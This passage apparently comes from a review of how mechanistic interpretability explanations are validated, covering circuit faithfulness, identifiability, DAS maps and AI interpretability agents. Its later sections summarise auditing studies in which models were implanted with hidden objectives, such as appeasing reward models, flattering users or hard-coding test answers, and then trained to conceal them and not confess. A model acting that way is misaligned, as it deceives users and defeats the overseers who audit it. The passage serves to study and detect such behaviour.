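In one experiment, the team replaced anything from a single component to 75% of a known or published circuit with components from outside it. In a second, it ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method found. The table shows the share of pairs misranked in the second experiment for the four language-model tasks. A faithfulness score unrelated to answer agreement would misrank about half of the pairs, or slightly fewer because of ties.

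| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The experiment with edited circuits shows that discovery methods do not cause the problem. Ranking by faithfulness put the worse circuit first in 4.4% of pairs of edited Greater-Than circuits under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with higher faithfulness was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

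Changing the score did not reliably help. The next table compares KL with the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, again for pairs of edited circuits.

| Task | KL, resampling | KL, zero ablation | Score gap, resampling | Score gap, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 19.5% | 2.9% | 78.7% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 53.4% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 18.6% | 6.3% | 16.8% |
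| Acronyms | 7.8% | 33.8% | 3.2% | 20.2% |

On IOI, the score gap had the lowest misranking rate in the table under resampling and the highest under zero ablation. The misranking may be partly because Geng and colleagues treated a larger gap as better, even if it exceeded the full network's. A third score, based on probabilities, misranked 53% of the Docstring pairs even under resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the misranking to context distortion. Components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it. Replacing those signals puts the circuit under unusual conditions, in which a worse circuit might happen to perform better.

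To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals, looking for one that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness on the validation prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set that worked on the validation prompts also worked on the other prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

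### How serious the problem is

The strongest evidence concerns zero ablation. In one InterpBench network, the known circuit gave the network's answer 99.9% of the time. Replacing 75% of its edges lowered average agreement to 10.8%, yet all 30 of these altered circuits had higher faithfulness than the known one under zero ablation. We know this ranking is wrong without relying on answer agreement, because the network's makers specified its circuit. Zero ablation may have lowered the known circuit's score by removing constant signals from outside it.

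Resampling was much more reliable in the same networks. Faithfulness and answer agreement disagreed in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a known circuit and an edited one, and the difference in answer agreement was always below five points.

The results for language models are harder to interpret because answer agreement is itself a behavioural test, measured in a network with resampled signals. When faithfulness also uses resampling, both scores come from the same kind of altered run, so context distortion can't fully explain why they disagree. The scores also differ in what they measure and which prompts they use.

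KL divergence and answer agreement can rank circuits differently. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit reverses these figures, and another gives "Mary" 99%. The first gives the wrong answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, while the second gives the right answer with a divergence of 1.57. The first is arguably the better description of the network, even though answer agreement would rank it lower.

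Many of the misranked pairs also differed very little. Across the four language-model tasks, faithfulness with resampling misranked 959 pairs of discovered circuits, and the median difference in answer agreement was 0.67 points. With 100 prompts and three replacements each, that is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. If two circuits differ on ten answers, and one does better on six and the other on four, another sample could easily reverse their order. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs (0.7%) were misranked and differed by at least five points, and the proportion was the same for edited circuits.

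Some of the circuits reproduced the network's behaviour poorly. The published Docstring circuit gave the network's answer on only 34% of prompts, so even the best circuit of that size might leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

The restoration experiment is weaker evidence than 96 out of 100 suggests. Each pair got up to 50 attempts, and even a 7% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success in about 97% of pairs if the attempts were independent. Confirming each success on new prompts rules out some flukes, but not the possibility that restoring the signals corrected the ranking for the wrong reason. The team did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and measure how often it made the worse circuit score higher. If that happened nearly as often as the corrections did, the experiment would mainly show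 that close rankings are easy to reverse.

Despite these objections, zero ablation can seriously misrank circuits, and a small lead in faithfulness is poor evidence that one circuit is better than another, even with resampling. The study doesn't show that measuring faithfulness with resampling often leads to large mistakes.

### Choosing an ablation and a score

The right test depends on what the circuit is claimed to explain. Miller and colleagues give the example of an IOI circuit that should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all. Substituting activations from sentences that also call for a name would leave this part of the computation intact, so they recommend zero ablation here. Given the misrankings above, it would be sensible to repeat the test with activations from unrelated text, which would also remove the information that a name is needed.

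| Claim about the circuit | Ablation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| It determines how strongly the network prefers one answer to another | Resampling from similar prompts | Difference from the full network's score gap, measured on each prompt |
| It gives the same answers as the network | Resampling from similar prompts | Answer agreement, including the network's mistakes |
| It reproduces the network's uncertainty too | Resampling from similar prompts | KL divergence |
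| It includes whatever makes the network give this kind of answer | Zero ablation, checked against resampling from unrelated text | KL divergence |
| Its components compute specific values | Causal scrubbing | Share of performance kept |

Miller and colleagues also recommend ablating edges if the claim is about edges, and at specific positions if the claim specifies them. Mean ablation can replace resampling when many similar prompts are available, but it is worth checking that both give the same ranking.

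Comparing circuits that perform similarly takes more prompts than Geng and colleagues used. Suppose that on 2% of prompts only the first of two circuits matches the network, and on 1% only the second does. Distinguishing this one-point difference from chance would take roughly 1,200 prompts. With only 100, it would be better to report a tie and compare the circuits on completeness, or on new inputs for which they predict different answers.

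## When several explanations pass the same tests

More prompts can separate two circuits that perform differently, but not two explanations that pass a test equally well on every input. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the criteria in use. Méloux and colleagues borrowed the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely.

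In their sense, two explanations conflict only if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Conflicting explanations may describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A neuron-by-neuron account and a looser description of the network's overall strategy don't conflict, because both can be true.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its components compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification (IOI). Others propose an algorithm first and then look for activations that could hold its variables, usually judging the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Either approach can find more than one location and more than one algorithm.

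### Every explanation of a tiny network

To see how often several explanations pass the same tests, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could check every possible circuit.

Starting with circuits, they ran each one with the rest of the network removed and kept those that got every answer right. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for cut-offs that would turn its activation into the output of a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

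The search that started with algorithms tested only two formulas for XOR. It found 159 ways to assign the formulas' intermediate values to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), not counting narrower versions of the same assignment. Both formulas had assignments with perfect IIA.

In another of their XOR networks, two neurons in the first hidden layer of one circuit, P and Q, have rival interpretations. Under interpretation A, P computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and Q computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). Under interpretation B, P computes NOR and Q computes NAND.

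| Inputs | Activation of P | P in A | P in B | Activation of Q | Q in A | Q in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 | Above 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 1 | 0 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 | Below 0.230 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so both interpretations give the right answer for every input. They differ only in their cut-offs. Each neuron's activation falls into three ranges, one for each possible number of 1s in the input, so part of the ambiguity comes from treating every neuron as a two-valued gate.

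An interchange intervention would rule out at least one of these two interpretations. Suppose both base inputs are 1, and P takes its value from a source with a single 1. Under A, NAND changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 1. Under B, NOR stays at 0, so the output should stay at 0.

The total of 45,500 therefore comes from a weaker test than interchange interventions. It also includes interpretations that barely differ. This circuit has 24 interpretations, some of which differ only in what a later neuron would do if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, a combination no input can produce.

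Interchange interventions reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. In the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Two of the four are the same rule written differently, and the other two add a redundant step, so there were fewer than four distinct algorithms. The location was still ambiguous, because one formula requires a neuron that detects whether at least one input is 1, and two neurons each fitted that role perfectly.

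The test was also quite easy to pass, because two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source, and the team calculated IIA for one variable at a time. A task with more inputs, or swaps of several variables at once, would give a wrong explanation more chances to fail.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 for the circuit-first search and 8 for the algorithm-first search. With five, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

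By contrast, when networks were trained to compute between one and six logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then did not change significantly. A likely reason is that a network computing more gates has less spare capacity in which alternative explanations can fit.

This makes it hard to predict what happens in language models, which are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could disappear at larger scales, but argue that someone would need to show that it does. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Each could complete any working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

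### Maps that can match anything

The XOR study mostly looked for variables in individual neurons, but a network may spread a variable across a whole layer. Researchers can search for such variables with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a linear map so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

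Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Some map will then match any algorithm for a task to any network with perfect IIA, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Activations at every layer identify the input exactly.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
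- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activations identify the input, the map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them and give each variable its own coordinates. A swap may then create a combination of values that no single input produces. The map can convert that combination into whichever activation makes the network give the predicted answer, so in effect the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

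The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On IOI, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. With a flexible map, the algorithm had perfect IIA on Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. It also matched, though less accurately, the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which had not learned the task.

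Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again, because a linear map can fail. On the largest Pythia model, a flexible eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn IOI at about step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, so a low score could mean that either the algorithm or the assumption of linearity is wrong. The choice of map also affects conclusions about where the network stores a variable. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the relevant variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer with linear maps, but flexible maps found them equally well in every layer. Even linear maps sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they were learning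 part of the task too.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on names it had not seen in training, its IIA was low. One of the three algorithms they tried on the comparison task also stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. A flexible map that works on new names is therefore much better evidence than one that works only on familiar names in new sentences. The evidence would be stronger still if the same procedure failed on an untrained network.

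### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

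Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and an analyst swaps the activations along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the analyst had swapped the input. This happens because the two inputs produce different values of h₁, and the swap adds half of that difference to h₂, which affects the output. Swapping either h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

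Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. At 100% the gap disappears, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

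| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that the next components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole layer slightly increased the gap. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in MLP layers, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions inside GPT-2's MLP layers do not affect the layers' output. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, since all information passed forward at a position goes through it.

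Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped create DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They think the activations that real inputs produce will usually vary partly in directions that later components ignore, so finding such variation doesn't discredit an explanation.

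To show this, they applied the removal check to h₃ in the copying network. After removing the part of its direction that the output ignores, they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the unit that really carries the signal. However, this result depends on the length of the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remaining direction to that length gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because the output depends on only one combination of hidden units, and only that combination remains in both cases. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

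The reply is more persuasive about GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the search, names switched in about 4% of cases in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They also note that the score gap can shrink without changing any answers, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because a circuit's task is often spread across several components.

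Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for factual recall, such as one that changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. It only had to reproduce the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two teams agree that this MLP layer contributes little to IOI. Makelov and colleagues showed that intervening on a direction can change the output as intended even if the network does not normally use that direction. Wu and colleagues showed that ordinary checks, such as requiring high IIA on new examples, would have exposed the main cases. It is less clear how often a direction that passes those checks still relies on a dormant pathway.

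Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the copying network, choosing different axes for the hidden units would make the misleading direction look like the one that carries the signal. But they argue that in a real model this would mean mixing activations from attention heads and MLP layers, which seem to have different functions.

### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

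Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this question in pretrained language models, in response to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Removing random neurons had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons or that removing a different group wouldn't have the same effect.

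Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with their activations on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). He then tried all 4,096 subsets. The table shows how often the full group made a model prefer the first step's answer, and how often two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same.

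| Model | Answers changed by the full group | Of these, cases with non-overlapping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 neurons never changed an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four to eight neurons, depending on the model.

Two sufficient subsets may be parts of the same mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 0.6. Any four of them can change the answer, so the 12 split into three non-overlapping sufficient subsets even if they all do the same job. The effects in Yavuz were close to additive, so this could explain many of the cases. It would also explain why non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases with a small lead, against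 4 of 13 with a larger one). However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the results.

The results show that a sufficient group is often not unique, so saying that certain neurons change the answer is a weaker claim than saying they are the mechanism. The results cover only neurons that Yavuz had already selected, and only changes at the last position in the prompt. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about whole circuits. According to Yavuz, they found circuits in large language models that had different structures but were all sparse and faithful for the same task.

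Yavuz also found that a group of neurons can look important without carrying the information in question. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on multiple-choice questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with values from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The 12 neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on for every question, and there was no sign that they store facts about particular cities.

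### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing among rival explanations by asking only whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They call this interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every network that implements the same algorithm, so the method samples them by taking networks A and B and changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then checks whether one altered version of A resembles another altered version of A more closely than it resembles B, and repeats the comparison starting from B. The similarity measure is based on how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into the other's.

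If the networks use the same algorithm, their own versions should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is how often a network's own version was closer, out of two comparisons per round. With 100 rounds, s = 110 gives a congruity of 0.9, and s = 200 gives 0.

If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could save a lot of work by studying the small one. Sun and Toneva's results suggest that researchers could study how Pythia models perform IOI by examining the version with 160 million parameters instead of the one with 2.8 billion.

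However, the identifiability problem still partly affects the method. Applying it requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and for IOI that information came from published circuits. If several circuits are equally faithful, the choice among them could affect the score. The method also measures similarity with linear functions, which assumes that networks that implement the same algorithm encode its variables in linearly related ways. Sun and Toneva's tests on networks with known algorithms support that assumption for one small task.

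### Whether uniqueness matters

Some researchers think that understanding a network requires a unique explanation. If two incompatible explanations pass every test, we don't know which computation the network performs, and the explanations may make different predictions in situations nobody has tested. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest testing each explanation in several ways and applying stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's internal states and requiring a justification for whatever it leaves out.

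On a more pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to support useful predictions or control. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Similarly, an engineer who wants to change a model's answer may not care which of two groups of neurons to edit. Méloux and colleagues interpret the reply by Wu and colleagues partly this way, since directions found by DAS can help with prediction and control even if other explanations exist.

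The pragmatic view works best when the explanation will be used under conditions like those of the test. It is weaker for safety, where people often want to know how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Rival explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions already tested, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree about every experiment.

A third position is that researchers should say what would have to be true for their evidence to support their explanation. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification". They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain what would identify the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Economists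 already follow a similar norm. It has not ended their disputes, but it gives critics something specific to test.

The table pairs three of the assumptions Lin and Liu list with results that would count against them.

| Method | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations along a direction | The swap does not activate a dormant pathway | The effect disappears when the whole layer is swapped |
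| Fitting an alignment map | The search finds a real match instead of creating one | The map works equally well on an untrained network |
| Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) | The dictionary contains the network's own features | SAEs of different sizes find different features |

Lin and Liu cite evidence of the last kind from Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

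Disclosure is compatible with either view of uniqueness and takes little effort. Its main weakness is that researchers could list assumptions without testing them seriously. Some assumptions are very hard to test on a language model because nobody has a list of its true features. Researchers can test those assumptions on constructed networks first, but they would still have to argue that the result carries over to the language model.

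## Checking explanations written in words

Many interpretations are sentences, such as "this head copies the name that appears only once", and AI models now write a growing share of them. A sentence can sound right without ruling anything out, so a validator has to turn it into predictions that could turn out to be false.

### From a sentence to a prediction

Some descriptions predict when a component is active. An independent reader can test "this neuron responds to French text" by using it to predict the neuron's activation on new texts, and the description is scored by how well the predictions match the actual activations. Interpretability scores for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are computed this way. Other descriptions predict the effect of an intervention. If a head "passes on which name is repeated", replacing its output with the one it produces on a sentence that repeats the other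 name should change the network's answer.

The result depends heavily on the choice of test cases. If every French text in the test contains accents, "responds to accented letters" will predict the neuron's activity just as well as "responds to French text", and only French text without accents can separate the two descriptions. A description like "helps process names" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify what should happen in any particular case.

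These tests compare a description with the network. Comparing the description with one that experts have published is often easier, but the result is then only as good as the experts' work.

### An AI analyst scored against experts

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to explain the 143 components of six published circuits, including those for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 and in a Pythia model. For each task, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, which it studied one at a time. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It could inspect attention, replace a component's output with its value on another prompt, or convert intermediate activations into scores for the next token (the logit lens). Claude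 then grouped components with similar roles.

A second model, GPT-5, scored the results by matching each description to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it rarely agreed with them completely. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component but did not consistently outperform a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

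The extra experiments may have added little, or the scoring may have been too coarse to detect what they added. Matching is a fairly lenient test when there are few descriptions to choose from. For example, the published circuit for completing a range of years has only two groups of components, so random matching would be right about half the time.

Some disagreements also raised doubts about the experts. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the Pythia model a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. That could still be its most common behaviour, and it may attend to the previous token more often on IOI sentences. But scoring agents against the experts' labels could penalise a more accurate description of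 the head.

### Signs of memorisation

Claude may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without providing experimental results, it listed specific heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because its analysis did not mention that the task was familiar, mostly avoided the published terms, and contained mistakes. For a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one without any experiments.

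Efe and colleagues tested for memorization in chip recovery by altering public designs. Haklay and colleagues instead altered the evidence, mixing real experimental results with randomly scrambled ones. Scores on IOI barely changed until scrambled results exceeded 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so Claude was not simply reciting the published circuit. But memory may still have helped it interpret the partly scrambled results, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar circuit.

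### Swapping components said to be alike

As an alternative to expert answers, Haklay and colleagues proposed testing whether components in the same group are interchangeable. They swapped the weights of two attention heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They did this separately for the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it passes on. They defined the distance between the two heads as the average change.

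A silhouette score then summarises how well the groups fit these distances. For each head it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Negative scores mean that heads are closer to another group than to their own. The table gives the averages for five circuits.

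| Circuit | Random groups | Agent's groups | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | −0.13 | 0.17 |

The test clearly separates the experts' groups from random ones, and it needs no published answers. However, it evaluates only the grouping, so an agent that correctly groups three heads but misdescribes what they do gets the same score as one that describes them correctly. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look alike, because swapping them changes almost nothing. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

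### Agents on circuits with known roles

Networks trained to follow known programs provide better ground truth. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* annotated 84 InterpBench circuits and tested an agent on them, leaving out the two IOI networks because language models might remember that circuit. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs code to test the proposal, with up to three attempts per component.

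The team scored whether the agent chose the right role category out of five, how well it described each component, and whether it worked out the network's overall task. Two AI judges graded the descriptions and the task answers, and the lower grade counted. The team also tried three of the models on ten components of Llama-3-8B that are involved, or appear to be involved, in adding three numbers. It based the reference descriptions for these components on its own interventions.

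| Model | Role category | Description | Task | Code that ran | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | Not tested |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, so an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. The description scores are more informative, and the best is only 0.59.

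Gemini had the best descriptions on the small networks and the worst on Llama. It often treated a component as a cause because the answer was visible in the component's activations, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. Ten components are too few for a reliable ranking, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on whether the benchmark predicts performance on ordinary models.

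Proposing a sensible hypothesis was usually easier for the agents than testing it. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Removing the testing stage lowered Claude's task score from 0.75 to 0.65 and Gemini's from 0.83 to 0.69.

The team also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. Claude Code matched the specialised agent's task score, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit, and a validator should check which experiments the agent ran.

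### Models with implanted behaviours

Researchers can also implant a hidden objective, belief or habit in a large language model and see whether auditors find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues created the best-known example, a version of Claude that appeases reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Researchers could use the other five to test whether it had learned the general goal of appeasing reward models or only a list of habits.

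Marks and colleagues then ran an auditing game in which four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. This is good evidence that such an audit can succeed, but it comes from only one model and four teams, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the test repeatable by using an AI auditor and many more models. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess. One used only examples of good concealment, and the other also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

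The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate for those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, interpretability tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

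Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. One target model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. SAEs revealed features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. AuditBench therefore measures a tool and an auditor together, and a stronger auditor could change the ranking of the tools.

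SAEs did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising success from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16. But this was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the gain may not carry over to new models. Allowing ten guesses also makes lucky hits more likely. Running the same auditor on the original Llama model would show how often the auditor's guesses include each behaviour by chance.

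### Whether implanted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to these tests is that narrow training leaves unusually obvious traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than one that relied on prompting. A harmful tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace, so a tool could do well on implanted behaviours and miss natural ones.

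AuditBench provides some support for this objection. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Testing a tool only on the easier group would have made it look much more effective than it is.

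Varying the training method is one remedy, because a tool that works on every kind of model probably doesn't depend on the traces of a single method. Sheshadri and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of ordinary conversations and conversations that demonstrated a behaviour. None of their tools uses the comparison between a model and its earlier version that revealed the traces to Minder and colleagues. But all 56 models come from narrow fine-tuning, and the team acknowledges that such models may be easier to audit than those whose problems emerged more diffusely.

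### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe an activation directly in words. Activation oracles are language models that take an activation as input and answer questions about it. They are trained on questions with known answers, such as what language the text that produced the activation was in. This limits training to questions researchers can already answer.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this limit by learning from reconstruction. Anthropic gives the reason: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Instead, one copy of the model (the verbaliser) writes a description, and another (the reconstructor) tries to recover the activation from the text alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the verbaliser's reward is essentially

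−‖h − ĥ‖²

Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that about 30–40% of the variance in activations is explained after this step, and 60–80% after further training.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't require true descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser writes "Tuesday" for every activation about Monday and "Monday" for every activation about Tuesday. The reconstructor trains alongside it and can learn the swap, so reconstruction can be perfect even though every description is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the text describes it faithfully.

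Experiments support the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related tool by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed individual claims in an NLA's descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. It concludes that the descriptions passed the reconstruction test because their gist was right, and that passing did not show that each claim was true.

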